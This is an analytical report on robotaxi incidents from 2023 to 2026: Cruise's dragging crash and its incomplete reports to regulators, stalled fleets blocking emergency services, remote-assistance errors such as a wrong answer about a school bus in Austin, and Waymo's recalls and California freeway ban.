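At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the lane ahead of a Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company told regulators. Exponent reconstructed this sequence:

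| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | It hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts moving again |
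| 5.8 | Up to 7.7 mph during this movement | It registers a fault and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The software had recognised and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it planned the robotaxi's route without allowing for a collision between them, or for the woman ending up in the robotaxi's lane. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi sped up slightly.

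Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems fair. But Exponent also said the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough to avoid contact. Software that braked when a person was hit in the next lane would have had about two seconds to respond.

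### Why it moved again

To choose a response after a collision, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit, based on where it had tracked the object just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side impact.

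A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for this side impact Cruise's rules called for a stop in the outermost lane, so that the car would not block traffic. The robotaxi was already in that lane and should have stayed there, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so it set off to find an acceptable place to stop.

Exponent identified the misread impact as the root cause, but the rule itself was also questionable. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. Cruise's rule therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting what might have been a person, if the impact seemed to be on the side. Exponent noted that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

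The robotaxi made its final stop without recognising that a woman was underneath it. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software registered as a fault. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have driven up to 100 feet or a whole block looking for a place to pull over.

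### What the remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona received a computer-generated video within seconds of a collision. In interviews with a colleague about a week later, one said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another reported seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify either account because one worker declined an interview and the other did not respond.

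Notes Cruise staff made before meeting NHTSA suggest that the car pulled over because remote assistance had classed the crash as minor. Exponent instead attributed the decision to the car's software. The timing supports Exponent, because the car moved again only 1.83 seconds after hitting the woman. A remote assistant in Arizona could hardly have received the video, judged the crash and sent an answer by then.

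The dragging lasted about seven seconds. To cut it short, a remote worker would have had to recognise that someone was under the car and stop it within that time. Remote staff could be more useful once the car had stopped, when emergency crews at the scene repeatedly told them to keep it parked and disable it.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman apparently underneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging in any of those meetings.

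Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and to answer any questions, but internet problems interrupted the video. After the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Nobody called NHTSA back to explain, although Cruise sent it the full video that afternoon. The DMV did not get a copy for another ten days.

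Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, filed on 3 and 10 October, also left out the dragging. Its communications staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior members of the team knew this was untrue. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed the robotaxi and omitted the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not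 interview the regulators.

A later criminal case makes the firm's conclusion look weaker. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to resolve a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Claims Journal (2024) reports a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but suspend the case while the company meets their conditions. No court tested the evidence of intent. NHTSA acknowledges that it received the full video before the first of the incomplete reports, so Cruise did not keep the dragging entirely secret from the agency, but its written account was still false by omission.

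The day after the October crash, Cruise engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company soon paused driverless operations everywhere. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash.

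Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

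### Cars in the way

Cruise's rule about leaving the traffic lane addressed a real problem. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They clustered in the traffic lanes and could not clear the road. Tandon and colleagues take this account from the city's legal challenge to Cruise's expansion, so it comes from an opponent of the company.

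San Francisco's transit agency complained that robotaxis repeatedly stopped without warning in front of buses, light rail and streetcars. Unlike a bus, a streetcar can't steer around a stopped car and has to wait for it to move. The agency also described robotaxis blocking fire stations and entering emergency scenes. Police officers sometimes had to contact remote staff to get a stopped car to move.

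A driverless car can still obstruct traffic after it pulls over. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, several robotaxis left the flow of traffic as intended but stopped where they partly blocked the road, including a ramp.

The most serious blocking incident in Tandon's collection happened in Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A Waymo stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance heading to the scene, until emergency workers took over and steered it away. Tandon and colleagues do not say how long this took or whether it affected any patient, so the incident is not evidence that the car caused a death. But emergency workers had to spend time moving the car while people nearby needed help.

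### A hundred cars at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Cars stalled in the middle of roads, and police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Gioino (2026) says that over a hundred cars stopped and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

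Police said passengers stuck in the cars could open the doors, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One passenger saw a message on the screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button and eventually got out alone, The Republic reports. On an elevated road, both staying in the car and walking away from it could be dangerous.

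The cause is less certain. Police blamed a system failure, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Unnamed industry insiders cited by EVMagz said a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars. Both could be true, since a fault could have triggered the safety response. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a video that appeared to show a resulting collision, but this is weak evidence that the stall caused a crash.

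When one driverless car stops, other drivers can usually get around it, and the company can send someone to fetch it. Stopping can be a serious problem when a shared fault affects many cars at once, because they can block each other's way out and need help from the same few people. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled Waymo's cars in a similar way. After a Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles and required local governments to strengthen safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

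### Perception, planning or control?

Tandon and colleagues sorted 11 reported incidents by the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. Perception means recognising what is nearby, such as a police officer's gesture, planning means deciding what to do, and control means carrying it out. They put seven of the incidents in two categories each. Control appears in seven cases, planning in six and perception in five.

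These counts cannot show which failure is most common. The 11 cases come from news reports and public records, five of them from a single California hearing, and the news is more likely to cover a blocked ambulance than an uneventful stop. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that reporting is inconsistent, but they hope the cases are representative.

Outsiders also struggle to diagnose a failure without the car's internal data. The classification attributes the Cruise dragging to perception and control, but Exponent's analysis also points to planning, because the rule for side impacts and the faulty map sent the car forward. Tandon and colleagues also appear to blame the woman's additional injuries on a sudden stop, but Exponent's timeline contradicts this, since the car dragged her after it had stopped.

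In several cases listed as stopping incidents, the car moved when it should have stayed put. Besides the Cruise car, one robotaxi drove away from police during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Another entry involves a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine.

### The case for stopping anyway

Stopping probably prevents many crashes, but nobody can count the collisions that would have happened if the cars had kept going. Complaints are therefore one-sided evidence, because people report the inconvenience and danger of a stopped car but not the collisions with pedestrians that stopping prevented.

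A simple calculation shows why software should often stay put when it is unsure. Let p be the chance that moving will injure somebody, H the harm of that injury and B the harm of blocking the road. Moving is better only if:

p < B / H

Suppose an injury is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then move only if the chance of injuring someone is below one in 10,000. If the car is blocking an ambulance, and that is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary delay, the acceptable risk rises to one in 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the software has to estimate both the chance of injury and the harm of blocking the road. The Cruise car badly underestimated the chance of injury, while a car that does not recognise an ambulance underestimates the harm of blocking it.

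Tandon and colleagues want cars to interpret gestures and spoken instructions, which would help with both estimates. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but in controlled tests without the smoke or bad weather of a real emergency. A car that follows a shouted order to move must still detect whether someone is underneath it.

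For now, the safest policy for a car that has hit anything that might be a person is to stay still until somebody has checked around and under it. This will sometimes block a street when the car has only hit a rubbish bin. The case for moving the car out of the way is much stronger when it has stopped without hitting anything because its software can't determine how to proceed.

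## Can people at a distance correct a driverless car?

People at a distance can help a driverless car that has stopped and sent them a question, and they can call for help after a crash. They can rarely prevent a collision, because they normally get involved only when the software requests it. They also make mistakes, and their answers may come too late when many cars need help at once.

### How a request works

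Most public information about remote assistance comes from the companies that use it. In early 2026 seven of them described their systems in letters to a US senator, Edward J. Markey. The accounts are broadly similar:

1. The software meets something it can't interpret with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure. The car often stops or slows down.
2. It sends a request to a remote agent, who can see views from its cameras. The request may include a plan for the agent to approve.
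3. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The software decides whether it can safely act on the answer, and the car carries on driving itself.

Remote agents' tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to finding a way around an obstacle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares the agent to a dispatcher advising a human driver. If no agent answers, its lorries are supposed to do something safe without help, such as pulling off the freeway.

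Waymo's cars may send a request to a remote agent even when the software is confident enough to proceed. According to Waymo's letter, agents answer within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. After replying, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Remote driving differs from remote assistance in where the human's input enters the vehicle's software. Shi and colleagues divide that software into sense, plan and act stages. Input that helps the software recognise something or choose a path is remote assistance, while input that goes directly to the controller or to the steering, brakes and accelerator is remote driving.

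The equipment in the control room doesn't determine whether an agent is driving the car remotely or giving remote assistance. An agent with a steering wheel and pedals could still be giving remote assistance if the software used the wheel and pedal movements only to classify a dark patch on the road as a shadow or an obstacle.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive a car remotely. As a last resort, they can take control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool for a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent could use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Under Shi's definition, using it would count as remote driving at any speed if the command went straight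 to the car's controls.

### What delay and a limited view do

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and the car receives each command after another. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. If someone drove a car remotely over such connections, the two delays would add 0.3 or 0.5 seconds to the driver's own reaction time. At 45 mph the car would travel another 6 or 10 metres in that time. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph it would travel 1.3 or 2.2 metres, still enough to reach a person standing in front of the car.

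The same delays hardly matter to a stationary car waiting for advice, because the agent takes much longer than that to look at the scene and answer. The greater danger is that the scene changes in those seconds, as when a gap in traffic closes or a child steps into the road. The software must therefore check the surroundings again before it acts on the answer. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

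Remote drivers and remote assistants both work with limited information. A remote driver can't feel the car brake or hit something, and can't lean forward to see past an obstruction. A remote assistant has the same cameras but often joins in the middle of a situation, with a narrow question to answer and little knowledge of what just happened. If the cameras don't show a relevant detail, the person has to make a judgement without it.

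### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, describes how the Waymo passed the bus.

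The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind the Waymo did the same.

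Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Passing a stopped school bus is a very common offence. *Senate Report*, an article in the trade publication School Bus Fleet, cites a survey that put violations at about 39.3 million in a year. The case is therefore poor evidence that robotaxis are worse than human drivers around school buses, but much better evidence of how remote assistance can fail, because the car had already done the right thing.

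The NTSB's March 2026 account gives no probable cause and does not explain the agent's answer. The vehicles passing between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly blocked the view, or the agent may have inferred from the other moving traffic that the signals were off. The agent may also have misread the picture or answered in a hurry. Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy.

A slow connection is an unlikely explanation. The Waymo had stopped and several vehicles had passed before the answer came, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden the signals.

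### Why the software accepted a wrong answer

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) rightly argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Still, the assurances are more believable for some kinds of advice than for others.

When an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against the sensor data and wait if, for example, a cyclist is in the way. In Austin the agent instead changed the software's interpretation of the scene. The software had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Once it treated the signals as inactive, driving on was a reasonable plan, and a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car if the lane ahead was clear.

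Shi and colleagues warn that if an assistant tells the software an area is safe to drive through, the software may ignore an object it had already detected there. They conclude that somebody then has to keep watching the car, because it may no longer reliably avoid a collision. Waymo's agents normally move on after answering, so an agent who has made a mistake may never see the result and has little chance to correct it.

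A wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting until the bus left or somebody corrected the answer, whereas the wrong "no" sent it past a place where children might have been crossing. Accepting both answers equally readily makes sense only if both mistakes do about the same harm. It would have been safer to keep the car waiting after a "no" until a second agent agreed or the bus moved off.

What the car would have done without a reply is uncertain. But it had stopped without human help and started again after a person answered, so in this case the person meant to add protection removed the protection that the stop had provided.

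### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene, where they work, how the companies train them and how long messages take to arrive (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The inquiry came from his office, not a committee, though people often call it a Senate investigation. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the company's agents work overseas.

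The answers below come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with the senator's office. Delays are for one direction only.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Direct control of the car | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | None | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | None | 100 to 140; at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | None | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
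| Nuro | United States | None | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | None, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | None | At worst 333 |

Waymo was the most specific about staffing. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines. Waymo says these agents don't continuously watch any cars, though Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the fleet, which could suggest that each of them watches about 43.

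Training and working hours vary by company. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws certification until the agent completes further training. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's shifts last less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

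Breaks improved performance in Mackworth's wartime experiments, but his subjects were watching for rare signals. When software alerts remote assistants to each problem, they may be more likely to answer too quickly than to stop watching.

Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025, and the firm confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but it does not show how often agents give wrong answers.

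Markey's main objections to overseas staff concern delay, security and driving licences, though the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local licence and trains them on American road rules, but Markey wants them to have passed an American driving test. His concern about road rules is reasonable. His argument about delay is weaker, because another tenth of a second makes little difference to a request that takes several seconds to answer. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

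### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, and most treated at least some operational details as confidential. Waymo also declined to provide its internal rules or a list of crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had no such incidents.

May Mobility argued that the rates at which cars request remote help would mislead people, because companies count requests differently and the technology changes quickly. Waymo said the raw number is not material, since the software usually resolves the uncertainty before anyone responds. Both arguments have merit. A car that often requests confirmation may be safer than one that rarely does and makes the wrong decision.

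But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would answer much of Waymo's objection, because it leaves out questions that the software resolved by itself. The companies could also publish how often agents were wrong. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how common mistakes like the Austin answer are.

Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show how many requests there were.

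The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March 2026 and urged NHTSA to investigate. Markey also said he was preparing legislation on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report.

### When every car needs help at once

The missing request rates also matter because they determine how many people a company needs. The number of agents who would be busy all the time is:

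agents = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work every hour, enough to occupy about eight agents. If something unusual happens across the city and each car sends 30 requests an hour, the company needs 250 agents.

Even on a normal day, eight agents would be too few, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine agents and less than two seconds with 12. But 12 agents can answer only 24 requests a minute, so in the emergency the average wait would be about 39 minutes if every car waited for its answer and needed help again two minutes after setting off.

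San Francisco had a milder version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymos stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion.

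The backlog seems to have come mainly from many requests arriving together, or from requests that took much longer than 30 seconds, rather than from the number of signals alone. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. But Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, so it may have had fewer agents on duty that day, and some may have lacked the right certification. They also had to help cars in other cities.

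The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports from a later city hearing that at least three Waymos also directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Because of the surge, emergency crews also had to wait longer for an answer on the phone line Waymo provides for them, while its cars were in their way.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is only partly convincing. Waymo could have withdrawn cars sooner or had more staff ready, but the number of staff needed depended on how often the software produced the requests.

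During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce unnecessary requests to remote staff, but it also means people check fewer of the software's decisions.

Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they become overloaded. This can stop a queue from growing, but it does not immediately help the cars already waiting.

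More staff would not necessarily have cleared the streets. Smith noticed in pictures taken during the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent helps one car but the car in front can't move, both may stay stuck. Somebody has to see the whole jam and decide which car should go first, which is difficult if the company handles every request separately.

An earthquake could be worse, because it might damage roads and mobile networks as well as the power supply. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. After an earthquake, many cars would have to do so at once, possibly on streets full of debris.

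### What remote staff do well

Remote staff are most useful for tasks that can take a few minutes. After a Waymo hit a girl in Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services. A driverless car has no staff on board to make that call, and a passenger may be too hurt or frightened to make it.

At Waymo, a team of experienced agents in the United States deals with crashes, speaks to the police and passengers, and arranges towing. Tesla's staff can talk to passengers, unlock the doors and change the destination. Motional can send someone to the car if an agent can't solve the problem remotely.

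People are also good at recognising odd but harmless things, such as the empty bag in SAE International's example. If the car is stationary and the software still checks for obstacles, their help is fairly safe and can prevent a long blockage.

It is harder to decide whether remote staff should be able to move a car that will not move itself. After the Austin shooting, a police officer had to leave the scene to move the stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet. Tesla says its remote control can avoid the wait for emergency workers or company staff to reach the car in such situations. That is a good argument for allowing remote driving at walking speed while an obstacle check is still running. But after a crash, an agent who moves the car without knowing what is underneath could drag somebody, as the Cruise robotaxi did in 2023.

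## Do recalls and operating bans fix the behaviour behind an incident?

Recalls and operating bans fix the behaviour only partly, judging by two series of Waymo incidents. The company's robotaxis passed stopped school buses and drove into freeway work zones. Waymo updated the software in every affected car, but some cars then did the same things again. A recall can change a whole fleet within days, but it corrects only the causes that engineers have found. A ban takes the cars off certain roads at once, but the company still has to find the cause.

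### The school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. A local television station aired a video of the incident, and the news coverage led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October.

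The school district in Austin, Texas, fitted cameras to the stop arms of all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymos between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

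Waymo explained the defect in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software is designed to avoid delaying "priority vehicles", which include school buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

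Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

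School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 24 violations in Austin by mid-January 2026, five more than by mid-November. The weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.6, or to 0.9 if three of those weeks were school holidays and are excluded. The update may have helped, but counts this small also vary by chance.

The recall probably dealt with only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. The violation on 12 January, when a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer, began with the software's uncertainty about the bus's signals, which is a problem of recognition rather than priorities. Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on light patterns in various conditions, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after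 Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That suggests the software had difficulty reading the lights.

The recall query that NHTSA opened on 6 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix achieved nothing, because the period after it was much longer than the two months between the faulty update and the fix. A growing fleet also raises the count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

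*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a reading of the public document by the small website Bot Mutiny, says that a count of incidents can't show whether the fix worked without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. It also reports that the document withholds even the total count as confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, this is encouraging, because Austin's bus cameras were presumably still running when school resumed in August. But there could still have been violations without citations, because when a bus has no camera, a car that passes it illegally is cited only if a police officer sees it.

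### The freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five similar incidents followed on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

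On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The mistake differed from the one in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs on the ramp, because the Bay Area cars moved from an open lane into the closed one beside it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

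Elliot Slade was riding through a freeway work zone with his fiancée in May when the car sped up, even though there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He told CBS News that he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The June update made the cars better at recognising work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed any car that might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. All the cars had the software by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. The dates may differ because the first trips carried no paying riders.

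On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. Several officers had to block it with their patrol cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued testing with people behind the wheel. When the ban became public on 17 November, it had no end date, and Waymo did not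 say how long its own suspension would last. The public statements did not explain why the June update had failed to keep the three cars out.

### Why a fix may not hold

A work zone may be marked by a sign beside a ramp, a row of cones or a few lorries with flashing lights. Software that has learned to recognise some of these may still miss others. What engineers count as a work zone also matters. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The officers on Interstate 280 were clearing debris, so the improvement may not have applied there.

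A car can also recognise a work zone and still drive into it, if another rule takes priority over the one that should keep it out. Waymo does not explain in its filings how its software weighs one hazard against another, but an invented example shows why both causes in the recall matter. Suppose the software multiplies the probability of each danger by a penalty and chooses the option with the lower result. It estimates a 30% chance of a hazard in its own lane, with a penalty of 10, and it can avoid that hazard by moving into a lane that may be closed.

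| Situation | Staying in lane | Entering the other lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix: 90% sure of a work zone, penalty 2 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | Enters |
| After the fix: 90% sure, penalty 20 | 3 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Stays out |
| After the fix: unusual layout, only 10% sure | 3 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Enters |

The higher penalty solves the problem only where the software recognises the work zone. Raising it to 200 would also keep the car out of the work zone in the last case, but then a 2% estimated chance of a work zone, perhaps from one stray cone, would be enough to keep the car in a lane with a real hazard. The school-bus fix has a similar trade-off, because a car that always stays stopped may sometimes block an ambulance.

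Testing can also miss problems, because engineers know most about the failures that have already happened. If updated software handled 300 test encounters without a mistake, the formula used earlier for Tesla's injury record would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and only for encounters like those in the test. Waymo says it validated the school-bus fix before releasing it, but the release began six days after the company decided on the fix. Acting quickly was reasonable because school buses stop every school day, but it left little time to look for unfamiliar cases.

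A later update can also undo a fix. The school-bus defect came from an update, and the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. A test that the cars passed in November 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the software they run a year later, unless the company repeats the test for each release. In its reply to the recall query, Waymo said it looked forward to further work on recall processes for software that keeps learning and improving, according to Shepardson in *Les États-Unis ouvrent une nouvelle enquête sur les véhicules Waymo*.

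Shared software may explain why Waymo had five incidents on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. The company could limit the damage by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet after the first incident, but only if somebody notices that incident in time.

### What fleet updates do well

The same uniformity makes corrections fast. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. It owns all of them, so nobody could ignore the recall or switch off the remedy, as Tesla owners could with part of the Autopilot recall. A correct software fix changes how every car drives, while a $300 fine for passing a school bus changes the behaviour of one human driver at most.

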